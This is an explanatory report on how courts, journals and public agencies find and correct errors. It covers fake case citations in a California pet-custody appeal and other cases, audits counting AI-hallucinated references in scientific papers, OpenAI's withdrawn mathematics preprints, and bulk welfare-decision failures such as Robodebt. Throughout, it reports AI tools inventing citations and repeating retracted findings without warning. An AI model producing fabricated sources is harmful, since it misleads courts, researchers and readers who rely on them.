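The appeals court's opinion in *Campos and Munoz*, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, traces how two fake cases moved through the courts. The case began as a dispute over a dog called Kyra. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody and visits after he and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free.

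1. Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer citing *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden* on the importance of people's emotional well-being and stability. *Twigg* does not exist, and its citation belongs to a criminal case. There is a real *Teegarden* with a different citation, but it is about financial support for a disabled husband.
2. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a sworn statement to the family court. She had found it in a blogger's article on Reddit. Torres's reply did not question it.
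3. In September 2024 a court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, turned down Torres's request and told his lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer's draft cited both fake cases, and the court approved it.
4. Torres appealed. Only in his second attempt to revive the appeal, which the court had dismissed because he filed no opening brief, did he say that the cases were invented.
5. Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied a date and further citations for it, all of them false. When the court demanded a copy, she admitted that the case did not exist.

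Bonar said she had assumed someone had already vetted the citations because they were in the official court record. They were in the record partly because the opposing lawyer had similarly assumed that she had vetted them.

AI's role in this is less certain than some accounts suggest. The court said only that AI had apparently generated the fake version of *Teegarden*. Bonar conceded she might have obtained false information from AI tools, but nobody established where the blogger got *Twigg*. A commentary by the law firm AALRR nevertheless describes the case law as entirely fabricated by a computer program.

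#### Why the court called it an error

California law gives family courts discretion over who looks after a pet. A higher court will overturn such a decision only for abuse of discretion, which includes basing it on a mistaken view of the law. The appeals court readily concluded that a judge who relies in material part on nonexistent cases has not used discretion guided by law.

The court was concerned that the invented rulings might have led the commissioner to give well-being and stability more weight. It did not say that the commissioner was wrong to consider those factors, or could not have reached the same result using real cases.

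#### Why it left the order in place

The court found the error but held that Torres had forfeited the right to challenge it. His lawyer had written the order containing the fake cases and had not objected before the commissioner approved it. The court could have excused the forfeiture but declined, because that would have excused the lawyer's failure to check the citations. It fined Bonar $5,000 and upheld the order, so Munoz won the case even though the fake cases had come from her side.

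Torres also asked the appeals court to adopt a new test for pet custody. The court refused to consider the request because he had not provided a transcript or any other record of what people said at the hearing. Without one, nobody can tell whether the commissioner mentioned the fake cases aloud or Torres's lawyer added them while writing the order. If the lawyer added them afterwards, they could not have influenced the decision.

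### Should a late objection count?

Finality is the principle that disputes have to end, even if the result may be wrong. Forfeiture supports it by making people object early, when mistakes are easy to fix. If Torres's lawyer had looked up *Twigg* when Bonar's letter arrived, the commissioner would have ruled without it. Instead, three appeal judges were still dealing with it about 17 months after the hearing.

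Forfeiture also discourages tactical silence. Without it, a lawyer who noticed that an opponent had cited a fake case could say nothing, then keep a favourable ruling or use the fake case to appeal an unfavourable one. The California court said one purpose of the rule is to deter this kind of gamesmanship. Forfeiture also gives both sides a reason to check each other's citations, which matters when busy judges may not check them.

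But a lawyer can hold back an objection as a tactic only if the lawyer knows about the fake, and the opinion does not suggest that Torres's lawyer did. When the lawyer doesn't know, the rule mainly punishes carelessness, and the client bears the punishment. Munoz, Bonar, the commissioner and Torres's lawyer all failed to check, and Torres lost his chance to have the ruling overturned.

The public also has an interest that the parties cannot waive. The court published its opinion to stress that judges and lawyers must protect the legal system from fabricated law, yet it left in force an order that it said relied on fabricated law. A trial court order like this one does not bind other judges, so it may do little harm, but lawyers cited the CorMedix ruling, also non-binding, elsewhere within about three weeks.

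The Georgia courts reached the opposite result on partly similar facts. In *Shahid*, the husband's lawyer had cited the two fake cases in a filing before the judge ruled, so the wife's side also had a chance to catch them, but the appeals court still vacated the order. In *Payne*, the justices brought up the fake cases at the hearing. The clearest difference is that the losing side had not written the order in either case.

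If that is what matters, *Campos and Munoz* will affect few people. The California court called the circumstances highly unusual, and a lawyer whose own draft contains a fake case is in a weak position to complain about it. But the court relied on Torres's silence as well as the drafting. Later courts could apply the same reasoning to anyone who failed to look up an opponent's citations in time, including people without lawyers, who are the least able to check. Under a narrower rule, a party would forfeit the objection only if it knew about the fake case or had put it in the order. Knowledge is hard to prove, though, which may be why courts prefer a rule that doesn't depend on it.

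An appeals court can also ignore the fake cases and ask whether real law supports the result. The Andhra Pradesh High Court did this in the Indian property dispute. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents* reports that the court realised the four precedents were AI-generated, added a word of caution and upheld the order on its merits. This approach avoids a second hearing. But in February 2026 India's Supreme Court took up the case and said that basing a decision on such material was misconduct and not merely an error. Shivam Y.'s *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments in Andhra Case* reports that it also halted the trial court proceedings. An appeals court can also take this approach only if it knows what happened in the lower court, and in *Campos and Munoz* there was no record of the hearing.

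All of these problems would be rarer if judges checked draft orders before signing them. Under a California standard in force since September 2025, judges who use AI should verify its output, including material that others prepare on their behalf. Mixon reads this as covering orders that lawyers draft. On 13 March 2026, the day his article appeared, the appeals court amended its opinion to say that the standard seems to apply only when judges or their staff use AI. On that reading, the standard would not require a judge who never uses AI to check a lawyer's draft, though the court added that doing so is equally important.

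### Rulings that nobody appeals

These errors were found because someone with the skill to spot them had a reason to read the ruling closely. CorMedix was represented by a partner at a large law firm, and Mississippi by its attorney general's office. Payne's case reached a state supreme court. The side that wins has little reason to report a fake case in its favour, and a loser without a lawyer may not know how to find one. If nobody appeals, a more senior judge may never read the ruling.

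The public counts, such as Langham's eight US decisions in which a judge used AI, do not fill this gap. Charlotin lists the Indian case under "Judge", but he sorts cases by who used the AI, so an order like Payne's, which a prosecutor drafted, would presumably not appear there. Judges may also not disclose that AI was involved. Neals withdrew his ruling without mentioning AI, and the public learned of the intern's ChatGPT research only because a senator asked.

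The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. Appeals courts vacated the orders in *Shahid* and *Payne*, but those two cases don't show that most rulings with fake citations get corrected, because the uncorrected ones are mostly unknown. Estimating the number of uncorrected rulings would require checking a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed.

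## How many false references do journals find and correct?

Nobody has checked a random sample of court rulings for fabricated citations, but two teams of researchers have done something similar for science. They used software to look up the references in millions of papers, including papers that nobody had complained about. Their counts differ widely, but even the lower one is much larger than the number of cases in which a journal has acted.

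### How journals correct a published paper

The process usually starts when a reader who can't find a cited article writes to the journal's editor, or posts a comment on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss problems in published papers. The editor then asks the authors to explain. If their answer raises a suspicion of misconduct, the editor normally refers the matter to their university, which can interview people and examine files that a journal has no right to see. Afterwards, or while the inquiry is still going on, the journal can publish one of three kinds of notice:

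- A correction fixes a specific mistake and leaves the paper's findings in place.
- An expression of concern warns readers that the editors have doubts they have not yet resolved.
- A retraction covers the whole paper, which usually stays online with a label so that people who cited it can see what happened.

Confirming that a reference doesn't exist is quick, but finding out how it got into the paper takes longer. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* that PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct. Misconduct involves intent, which Hoch leaves to the authors' institutions to determine.

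People who aren't responsible for checking references find many of the false ones. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, reported in March 2026 that a librarian had found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist. Another paper cited a nonexistent article by the site's co-founder, Ivan Oransky. A reader is quite likely to notice a list that is mostly fake, but much less likely to notice one invented reference among fifty.

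A scientific paper also has no opposing lawyer to check its references. Someone who finds a nonexistent reference gains little by reporting it and may spend hours corresponding with a reluctant editor. Editors are not always more careful than their authors, either. Retraction Watch reported that the editors of one higher education journal co-wrote an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

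### Two counts of fabricated references

Zhao and colleagues tried to look up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from four collections. Three are from preprint servers, where researchers post manuscripts before peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is a 10% random sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

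The team's software searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. The team then used a language model to set aside items that were not academic works, cleaned up the remaining titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search on Google Scholar found some of those.

An unmatched reference may cite a real work whose title has been garbled or that the databases lack. The team therefore did not try to identify which individual references were fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they treated that share as the normal rate of harmless failures and counted only the excess above it. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had always failed to match and 14 now do, the estimate is four hallucinated references per 1,000.

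The excess grew fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample. The team estimates a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming the trends continued to December. The timing alone would not prove AI was responsible, but the rates are also higher in the branches of arXiv where the wording of abstracts suggests heavier AI use, and in the papers that show the strongest signs of it.

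Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the other count in May 2026, as a letter in *The Lancet*. They also used PubMed Central, but covered all the papers in its open access section from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, about 2.5 million. Unlike Zhao's team, they tried to identify individual fabrications. Their system searched for each reference in four databases and used AI to distinguish invented articles from real ones cited with, for example, an abbreviated title.

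A review of published biomedical papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* and ThePrint, an Indian news site. (Retraction Watch gives 4,406, apparently a misprint.) One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

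### Why the counts are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabricated references in one month for PubMed Central alone as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Part of the gap is due to coverage, since not everything in the archive is in its open access section. But Zhao's fabrication rate of 0.27% is also more than 30 times as high as the rate implied by Topaz's figures, which is roughly 0.008% of the references his team checked in papers from 2025.

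The most likely explanation is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. This left out 23% of the references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented article has no PubMed identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could get into the audit only if it carried another article's number.

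This could happen if a publisher's software fills in a missing identifier with that of the closest real article. A reader proposed this explanation in a comment under the Retraction Watch report, and argued that the most blatant fakes were probably among the references left out. The reader also searched for reference lists that named "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One, in a materials science journal outside the audit's scope, appeared to have at least nine invented references. The comment is anonymous and not a study, but the point about identifiers does not depend on it.

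An average paper in the audit had about 51 references, of which the team checked 39 and left out 12. For the overall rate to match Zhao's 0.27%, a little over 1% of the omitted references would have to be fabricated. That is plausible, particularly as the omitted group probably also contains many books, reports and websites that are harder to look up, but nobody seems to have tested whether the rate is that high.

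Zhao's count could be too high instead, because Zhao and colleagues attribute all of the growth in unmatched references to AI. If authors have begun to cite more very recent work, or more sources that the databases cover badly, some of the additional unmatched references would be real. Zhao and colleagues consider their total very likely a lower bound, because they were lenient about spelling and formatting and checked only whether a title exists, so a real title with invented authors would pass. These choices reduce the number of references counted as fake, but they don't account for a change in how often real references fail to match.

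To test its method, Zhao's team inspected many unmatched references by hand and checked whether the estimate held under other assumptions, while Topaz's team validated its AI system on 500 records. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods. A test of 500 records can show whether the references that a system flags are really fabricated, but it can hardly show how many the system misses. The team found only about one fabrication per 24,000 references checked, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain none.

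The lower count is more useful to a journal editor because it comes with a list of papers. Zhao's method gives only a total, with no way to tell which of the unmatched references it includes.

#### Checking by hand

Smaller audits of conference papers help to judge between the two. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined computing education research published since 2021. Their software flagged 464 of about 113,600 references as suspicious, and they searched for each of those by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no matching publication and some detail was demonstrably false, such as an impossible page range.

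At computing education's main annual conference, Denny and colleagues confirmed three hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers, about six times the share that Topaz found in biomedicine that year. The true share is probably higher, because among references with no match in the publisher's records, Denny and colleagues followed up only those that seemed to cite another computing education paper. Computing researchers may well use AI more than medical researchers do, but a strict hand count so much higher than Topaz's still suggests that his figure misses many false references.

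Accusing authors based only on a software match is risky. When the team checked 828 references whose listed authors didn't seem to fit, 229 were correct in the paper itself, and the error was in the publisher's database.

The problem is larger at other conferences. Denny and colleagues cite an audit by Sakai and colleagues, who used software and manual checks to examine three conferences on language processing and found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, reported 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. Many of these researchers study language models, so people evidently don't always check references even when they know that the models invent them.

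### What gets past moderators and reviewers

All of these references had already passed some kind of check. arXiv's moderators, assisted by automated screening, reject unsuitable submissions. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that hallucinations made up 2.2% of their references by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists. They seem to catch fabrications mostly by accident, because manuscripts that contain them tend to have other faults. The team estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv still got through.

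Peer review removes few of the remaining hallucinated references. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The comparison may slightly understate how well journals catch false references, because it excludes papers that editors rejected and because some of the unmatched references may have been real, so nobody had a reason to remove them. It could also overstate this, because authors may have deleted some of the fakes themselves while revising, without a reviewer noticing anything.

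A journal's reputation is only a limited guide to whether its references are real. In PubMed Central, the rate of hallucinated references was markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth. Among the journals in between, it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

Publishers' plans focus on screening new submissions. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with suspicious references to their authors, and usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small proportion of the list. PLOS said it was exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. Such screening would help, but it wouldn't correct papers already in print.

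### How many papers journals have corrected

In February 2026, Topaz's team checked the 2,810 affected papers in the Retraction Watch Database and other sources and found that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of them. About 45 papers had any notice. Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking, but that action is very rare.

Editors had probably received no complaint in most of the 98.4% of cases, because the audit was the first time anyone had looked, so the figure does not show how often they ignore complaints. Judging by how fast the rate grew, most of the papers also dated from 2025 or early 2026, so editors may not have finished any investigations they had begun. Repeating the check a year later, after the team had told every journal, would test much better whether editors act on false references they know about.

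But 1.6% probably overstates the share of fabrications that journals have dealt with, because it covers only papers on Topaz's list. If Zhao's estimate is anywhere near right, papers on nobody's list contain many times more fabricated references.

Topaz and his colleagues want publishers to screen the papers they have already published. They also propose that indexing services attach warnings that stay with bad references. Under both proposals, false references would be looked for systematically instead of being found through complaints. The cost would fall on publishers, which currently bear little of the harm.

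### Retract the paper or correct it?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter that a journal should retract a paper if it finds a fabricated reference in it. They wrote that authors take responsibility for everything in a paper when they put their names on it, and that retractions might lead others to check their references more carefully.

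David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the reference contributes to the paper's results. Topaz takes a similar view. He would retract papers whose conclusions rest on fabricated references, such as one in which 18 of the 30 references appear to be fake. He thinks a correction may be more proportionate when a paper has one or two fabricated references that are incidental to its findings. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

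The number of fakes is a poor guide to how much they matter, though. A single invented study could be the only source for a drug dose. Mohammad Hosseini, who works on research ethics at Northwestern University, criticised the *Lancet* letter for not separating references that serve as data from those that only supply background, a distinction he and Resnik wrote a paper about. The difference matters most for review articles, which draw their conclusions from the studies they cite. Topaz's team found that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in reviews than in other papers, so judging each reference by its role would still lead to many retractions.

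Much of the disagreement is about what a reader can infer from one fake reference. One peer reviewer who commented on the Retraction Watch report called fabricated references proof that the authors never read what they cited, and no longer trusted any paper containing them. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence for this view. They found that hallucinated references tend to credit already prominent scientists, and that the real references in the same papers also do so, more than those in comparable papers without fakes. AI tools may therefore have chosen many of the real references too, and the authors may not have read those either.

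But the results may still be right. A chemist can run a sound experiment and then let a chatbot write the introduction. Retracting that paper would lead readers to disregard a sound finding, which is also a kind of error in the record. Another commenter pointed out that other citation faults are much older than AI. Authors already cited papers that don't support their claims, or left out work that contradicts them, and journals don't retract every paper with these faults.

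One argument for automatic retraction is that it saves editors work. They only have to confirm that the reference doesn't exist, whereas judging its role means reading the paper closely, and there are thousands of papers. Deterrence is a weaker argument, because fines have not clearly made lawyers more careful, and an author who expects to lose the whole paper has a good reason not to report a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

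A journal could instead require authors to produce every source an affected paper cites and show where each one supports the text. If they couldn't, or if the argument failed without the fake references, the journal would retract the paper. Otherwise it would publish a correction. The people who made the mistake would then do most of the work. This check would also find fake references that nobody had reported, unlike the correction of Judge Wingate's order in Mississippi.

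A journal can fix a paper, but it can't fine the authors, and serious consequences usually have to come from an employer. In December 2025, for example, a professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references. One commenter on the Retraction Watch report mentioned proposals to bar offenders from submitting to a journal or conference for five years, and said they keep a personal blacklist in the meantime.

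### Delay, and what happens after a retraction

Figures on how long retractions take come mainly from papers whose errors had nothing to do with AI. Science Chronicle (2025) describes a study of COVID-19 research in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. The pandemic favoured quick retraction because unusually many scientists were reading each other's work, and with unusual urgency. As with the court rulings, the medians leave out errors that nobody has corrected.

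The difference exists partly because preprint servers let readers post criticism directly beneath a manuscript. That can warn others on the first day, before anyone has decided whether to withdraw it. When a journal reader writes privately to the editor, other readers get no warning.

By the time a journal retracts a paper, other work may already depend on it. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. The journal has since retracted the study over doubts that its findings were reliable, but by then other authors had cited it hundreds of times, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The retraction notice appears on the journal's page, not in the papers that cite the study or the posts that shared it. The study was about AI, and AI is not known to have caused its errors,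 but a paper with AI-caused errors would spread the same way.

Retracted work can also reach people through AI tools. Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The test used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer ones that search the web may do better. Gu worries that people who read only the answer will never see the retraction notice.

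Once other authors copy a fabricated reference into their own lists, it turns up in scholarly search engines as though it were a real work, and retracting the paper where it first appeared does not remove it.

### A correction that took one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts containing results from one of its unreleased models. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI published an explanation of the flaw with each withdrawn manuscript. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, clarifying assumptions and updating a reference, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*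 (2026).

OpenAI could act this fast because it was both author and publisher. No editor had to write to the authors and wait for their explanation, and no university had to investigate anyone's intentions. Losing three of 722 manuscripts also did the company little harm, while a young researcher with five papers has strong reason to fight a retraction.

The nature of the error made it easier to correct. Once someone points to a wrong sign in a proof, mathematicians can work out whether the argument holds without the error, and they rarely disagree for long. OpenAI also knew which manuscripts depended on the faulty construction, so it could withdraw all three together. In ordinary science, the researchers who have built on a bad result are scattered across the world, and the journal has no list of them. The manuscripts had also been public for only a day, so few people outside the company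 can have relied on them yet.

These errors came to light on the first day, when a great many mathematicians were paying attention, so the fast withdrawal does not mean that the remaining manuscripts are correct. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company welcomes mathematicians' scrutiny, tries to fix errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. A group called the Human Mathematics Association objected that mathematicians had never asked for the work, and urged them to stop collaborating with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao shared its statement. If many mathematicians stop collaborating, the company will have to find more of the remaining errors itself.

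## How do public agencies repair wrong automated decisions made in bulk?

When OpenAI found a fault in its mathematics manuscripts, it knew which ones were affected and withdrew them together. A public agency can also trace many wrong benefits decisions to one software fault, but withdrawing them does not undo the harm to people who have lost their income or been left with bills they did not owe, sometimes for years.

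Most of the well-documented cases involve older programs that apply fixed rules and are not AI in the modern sense. They are relevant because an agency that uses newer AI to decide cases in bulk will face the same task of repairing wrong decisions when the AI makes errors.

### How one fault produces thousands of wrong decisions

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets only their own cases wrong, but software repeats the mistake in every file that meets the same conditions, and it works much faster. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, produced 20,000 debts a week, about as many as staff had previously calculated by hand in a year (Carney 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

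Mistakes often arise when someone turns a law into a program. *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* by Gules-Guctas examined 71 US court dockets in which people challenged automated decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. The programs departed from the law because of flawed data, poor design choices or limits in what the system could do. The study covers only disputes that reached court, so it can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail.

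An appeal normally settles one person's case. If the agency corrects only that case, the program keeps making the same mistake and the other wrong decisions stand. To correct them all, the agency has to stop the program, work out when the mistake began, and list the decisions made since then. It then has to reopen each file, decide the correct result, tell the person affected, and pay them what they are owed.

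### What failed and who noticed

| System | What failed | Who found it, and when | People affected | What the agency repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survivor benefits | Rules approved some claims without the necessary evidence and got some payments wrong | Inspector general, nearly 5 years after the rollout began | At least 190 decisions in one year | Agency has not offered to reopen past awards |
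| Australian job seekers: cancellations for repeated failures | System skipped a judgement that the law required | Outside lawyers, after 17 months | 964 | A$872,964 to 604 people by December 2025 |
| Australian job seekers: cancellations for not "reconnecting" | System cancelled payments too early | The department, after nearly 4 years | Possibly more than 300,000 | Invitations to claim began in October 2026 |
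| Robodebt, Australia | System averaged people's income over the year | Staff and welfare groups, in the first year | 526,000 | About A$2.4 billion, including cancelled debts and settlements |
| MiDAS, Michigan | System treated any discrepancy as fraud | State auditors, in a later review | More than 40,000 accused in two years | Repayments and damages through settlements |

All of these systems applied fixed rules.

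#### Survivor benefits in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who died because of their military service. Since 2020, software has read data from scanned death certificates and application forms, applied preset rules and approved some claims without human involvement. It sends staff the claims it cannot approve.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) examined a sample of 160 approvals, out of about 8,100 made between September 2023 and August 2024. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that at least 190 decisions led to incorrect payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Only nine sampled decisions had payment errors, too few for a precise estimate, so the auditors reported the low end of the range. Their central estimates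 were 418 decisions and $6.7 million.

*A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes one error in which the system approved $22,692 for a family two days after they applied. It apparently treated hypertension, which had killed the veteran, as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

Nearly all of the 8,100 decisions also broke rules on what the agency must tell families, such as which evidence it used. In April 2020, an analyst at the agency reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The agency closed the report that month without changing anything, and the auditors found the same problem years later.

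The auditors briefed the agency in March 2025, then found similar errors in 20 decisions from that September and October. According to VA OIG, the agency has since carried out two of the three recommendations, including a stricter checklist for reviewing automated decisions. The third, to fix the automation itself, remains open. The auditors did not ask the agency to reopen past awards, and the agency did not offer to.

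According to MeriTalk, an earlier audit of the same automated system estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 death benefit claims contained an error.

#### Cancelled payments in Australia

Many Australians on unemployment benefits have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules run largely by software, penalises those who do not. After repeated failures, a person can lose at least four weeks of payments.

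Until April 2022 the law required officials to impose a penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave them discretion, so they also had to consider whether a penalty was the right response. But nobody changed the software, and according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it still cancelled the payment automatically when an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse.

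The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had drafted the change itself. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Quality checks also missed this. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. DEWR then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

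The people who lost their payments could hardly have reported the error. When a payment stops after a missed appointment, the recipient has no reason to suspect that an official should have considered one more question, unlike someone billed for money they never received, who can see that the bill is wrong.

DEWR discovered a second fault in September 2024, while changing the software. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces it to December 2020. People with suspended payments had four weeks to do what the department asked, but the system generally cancelled their payments before the four weeks were up. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) cites an analysis in The Guardian, according to which more than 300,000 Australians had their payments illegally cancelled.

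#### Robodebt and other false accusations

Robodebt ran from 2016 to 2020. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the benefits they had claimed. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the system would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no work, and demand money back.

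People noticed the error almost at once, but the government failed for years to confirm and reverse it. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, government staff raised concerns in early 2016, and a national welfare organisation asked for the scheme to be suspended that December. Senior officials, who wanted the savings, dismissed the warnings. The scheme continued until after a federal court ruled against it in November 2019.

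Carney counts 794,000 false debts raised against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a later settlement raised the total to about A$2.4 billion. The court approved the final A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, about six years after the scheme ended.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the MiDAS system in 2013. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the system flagged any discrepancy in a person's data, however minor, as fraud and gave the person ten days to respond. The agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid out. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the fraud cases and found that 93% did not involve fraud.

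In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The system combined rules with a self-learning model that helped choose which claims officials checked. Moynihan notes that the scandal brought down the government, and Carney cites research that blames weak control by parliament and the courts.

### Working out who is owed what

DEWR identified all 964 people affected by its first fault, but found it harder to decide what to pay them. It had cancelled their payments 985 times. Of those affected, 46% were First Nations Australians, who make up 16% of people using the employment service.

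DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had made the judgement the law required. Its reviewers therefore had to make that judgement themselves, sometimes more than three years late. By 1 December 2025 they had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received an average of about A$1,445, close to four weeks of benefits.

DEWR's approach has some logic. The government scheme it used compensates people for actual losses, and the error caused no loss to a person who would have lost the payment anyway. An appeals court reasons similarly when it ignores a fake citation and asks whether real law supports the result.

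The Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless found DEWR's approach neither fair nor reasonable. The cancellations were unlawful whatever an official might have decided, and the department's mistake now forced people to find evidence from years earlier. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. In its first letters, DEWR did not tell people when the cancellation had happened.

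Old files are also a poor basis for this kind of judgement. The Ombudsman found the employment companies' notes on people's circumstances were often minimal. Between July and September 2024, when officials decided that someone could not meet their obligations, the reason in 61% of cases was something the person had only just disclosed, which a reviewer who sees only the file will miss. DEWR did let people it had turned down send more information, but only 54 of roughly 300 did.

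Paying everyone would have been simpler. At the average amount DEWR recommended, compensation for all 985 cancellations would have cost about A$1.4 million, about A$500,000 more than it had recommended by December 2025. The real difference would be smaller, because DEWR would not have had to pay for individual reviews. Paying the same average amount to 300,000 people would cost more than A$400 million, so it is easier to see why a government would want to check those claims.

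For the second fault, DEWR is searching its data for people who are probably eligible and emailing them to invite them to claim. Under DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement is usually enough to claim the missed benefits. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR promises letters that explain what the cancellation was for and when it happened, and lets people claim for other losses at the same time. These changes address several of the Ombudsman's criticisms. But people must apply to be paid, so someone who has changed their email address since 2020 or no longer trusts the department may get nothing.

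DEWR resumed this type of cancellation on 26 October 2026, when invitations had only just begun. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, points out that the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the now-resumed rules in one year before the pause. If the corrected system still has faults, new errors could accumulate while the department compensates people for the old ones.

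### Errors that cost the state and errors that cost claimants

Governments tend to look harder for money they have overpaid than for money they have wrongly withheld. The US federal government measures states' error rates in paying food benefits, and a new law makes states cover part of the cost depending on those rates. Wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error, according to Route Fifty.

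Michigan's health department, which did not run MiDAS, has responded with an AI tool, built on a Google platform, that looks for likely errors before the state pays. Staff still make the decisions. But the state can improve its score without finding anyone it wrongly turned away, and could even do so by rejecting more doubtful cases.

Robodebt and MiDAS show a more extreme version of this bias. Moynihan calls a government's drive to recover money it thinks it has overpaid "clawback logic", and warns of what happens when this drive overrides everything else. A government can deduct a debt from someone's tax refund or pass it to a debt collector, while people whom the government owes money have no such powers.

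The VA audit covered only approvals, so it could not have found families the agency wrongly refused. It did count underpayments, such as missing caregiver allowances, although Nieberg describes all $2.7 million as overpayments.

Auditors sometimes pursue errors that hurt claimants. Michigan's auditor general exposed the false fraud findings. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that staff made errors in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases in which they proposed or made cuts to veterans' disability payments. Auditors also have a good reason to look for overpayments, because recipients rarely complain about them.

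An agency can routinely search every file for overpayments, but the reviews that uncovered wrongly withheld money were occasional and usually came years late. Between those reviews, claimants depend mostly on their own complaints to recover the money.

### Are software errors easier to correct than human ones?

A defender of automation could argue that bulk errors are easier to repair than scattered ones, because programmers can correct a faulty rule once for every future case and list the past cases with a database search. There is no such shortcut for human errors, so someone would have to reread all 27,100 disability files to find all 9,300 faulty cases.

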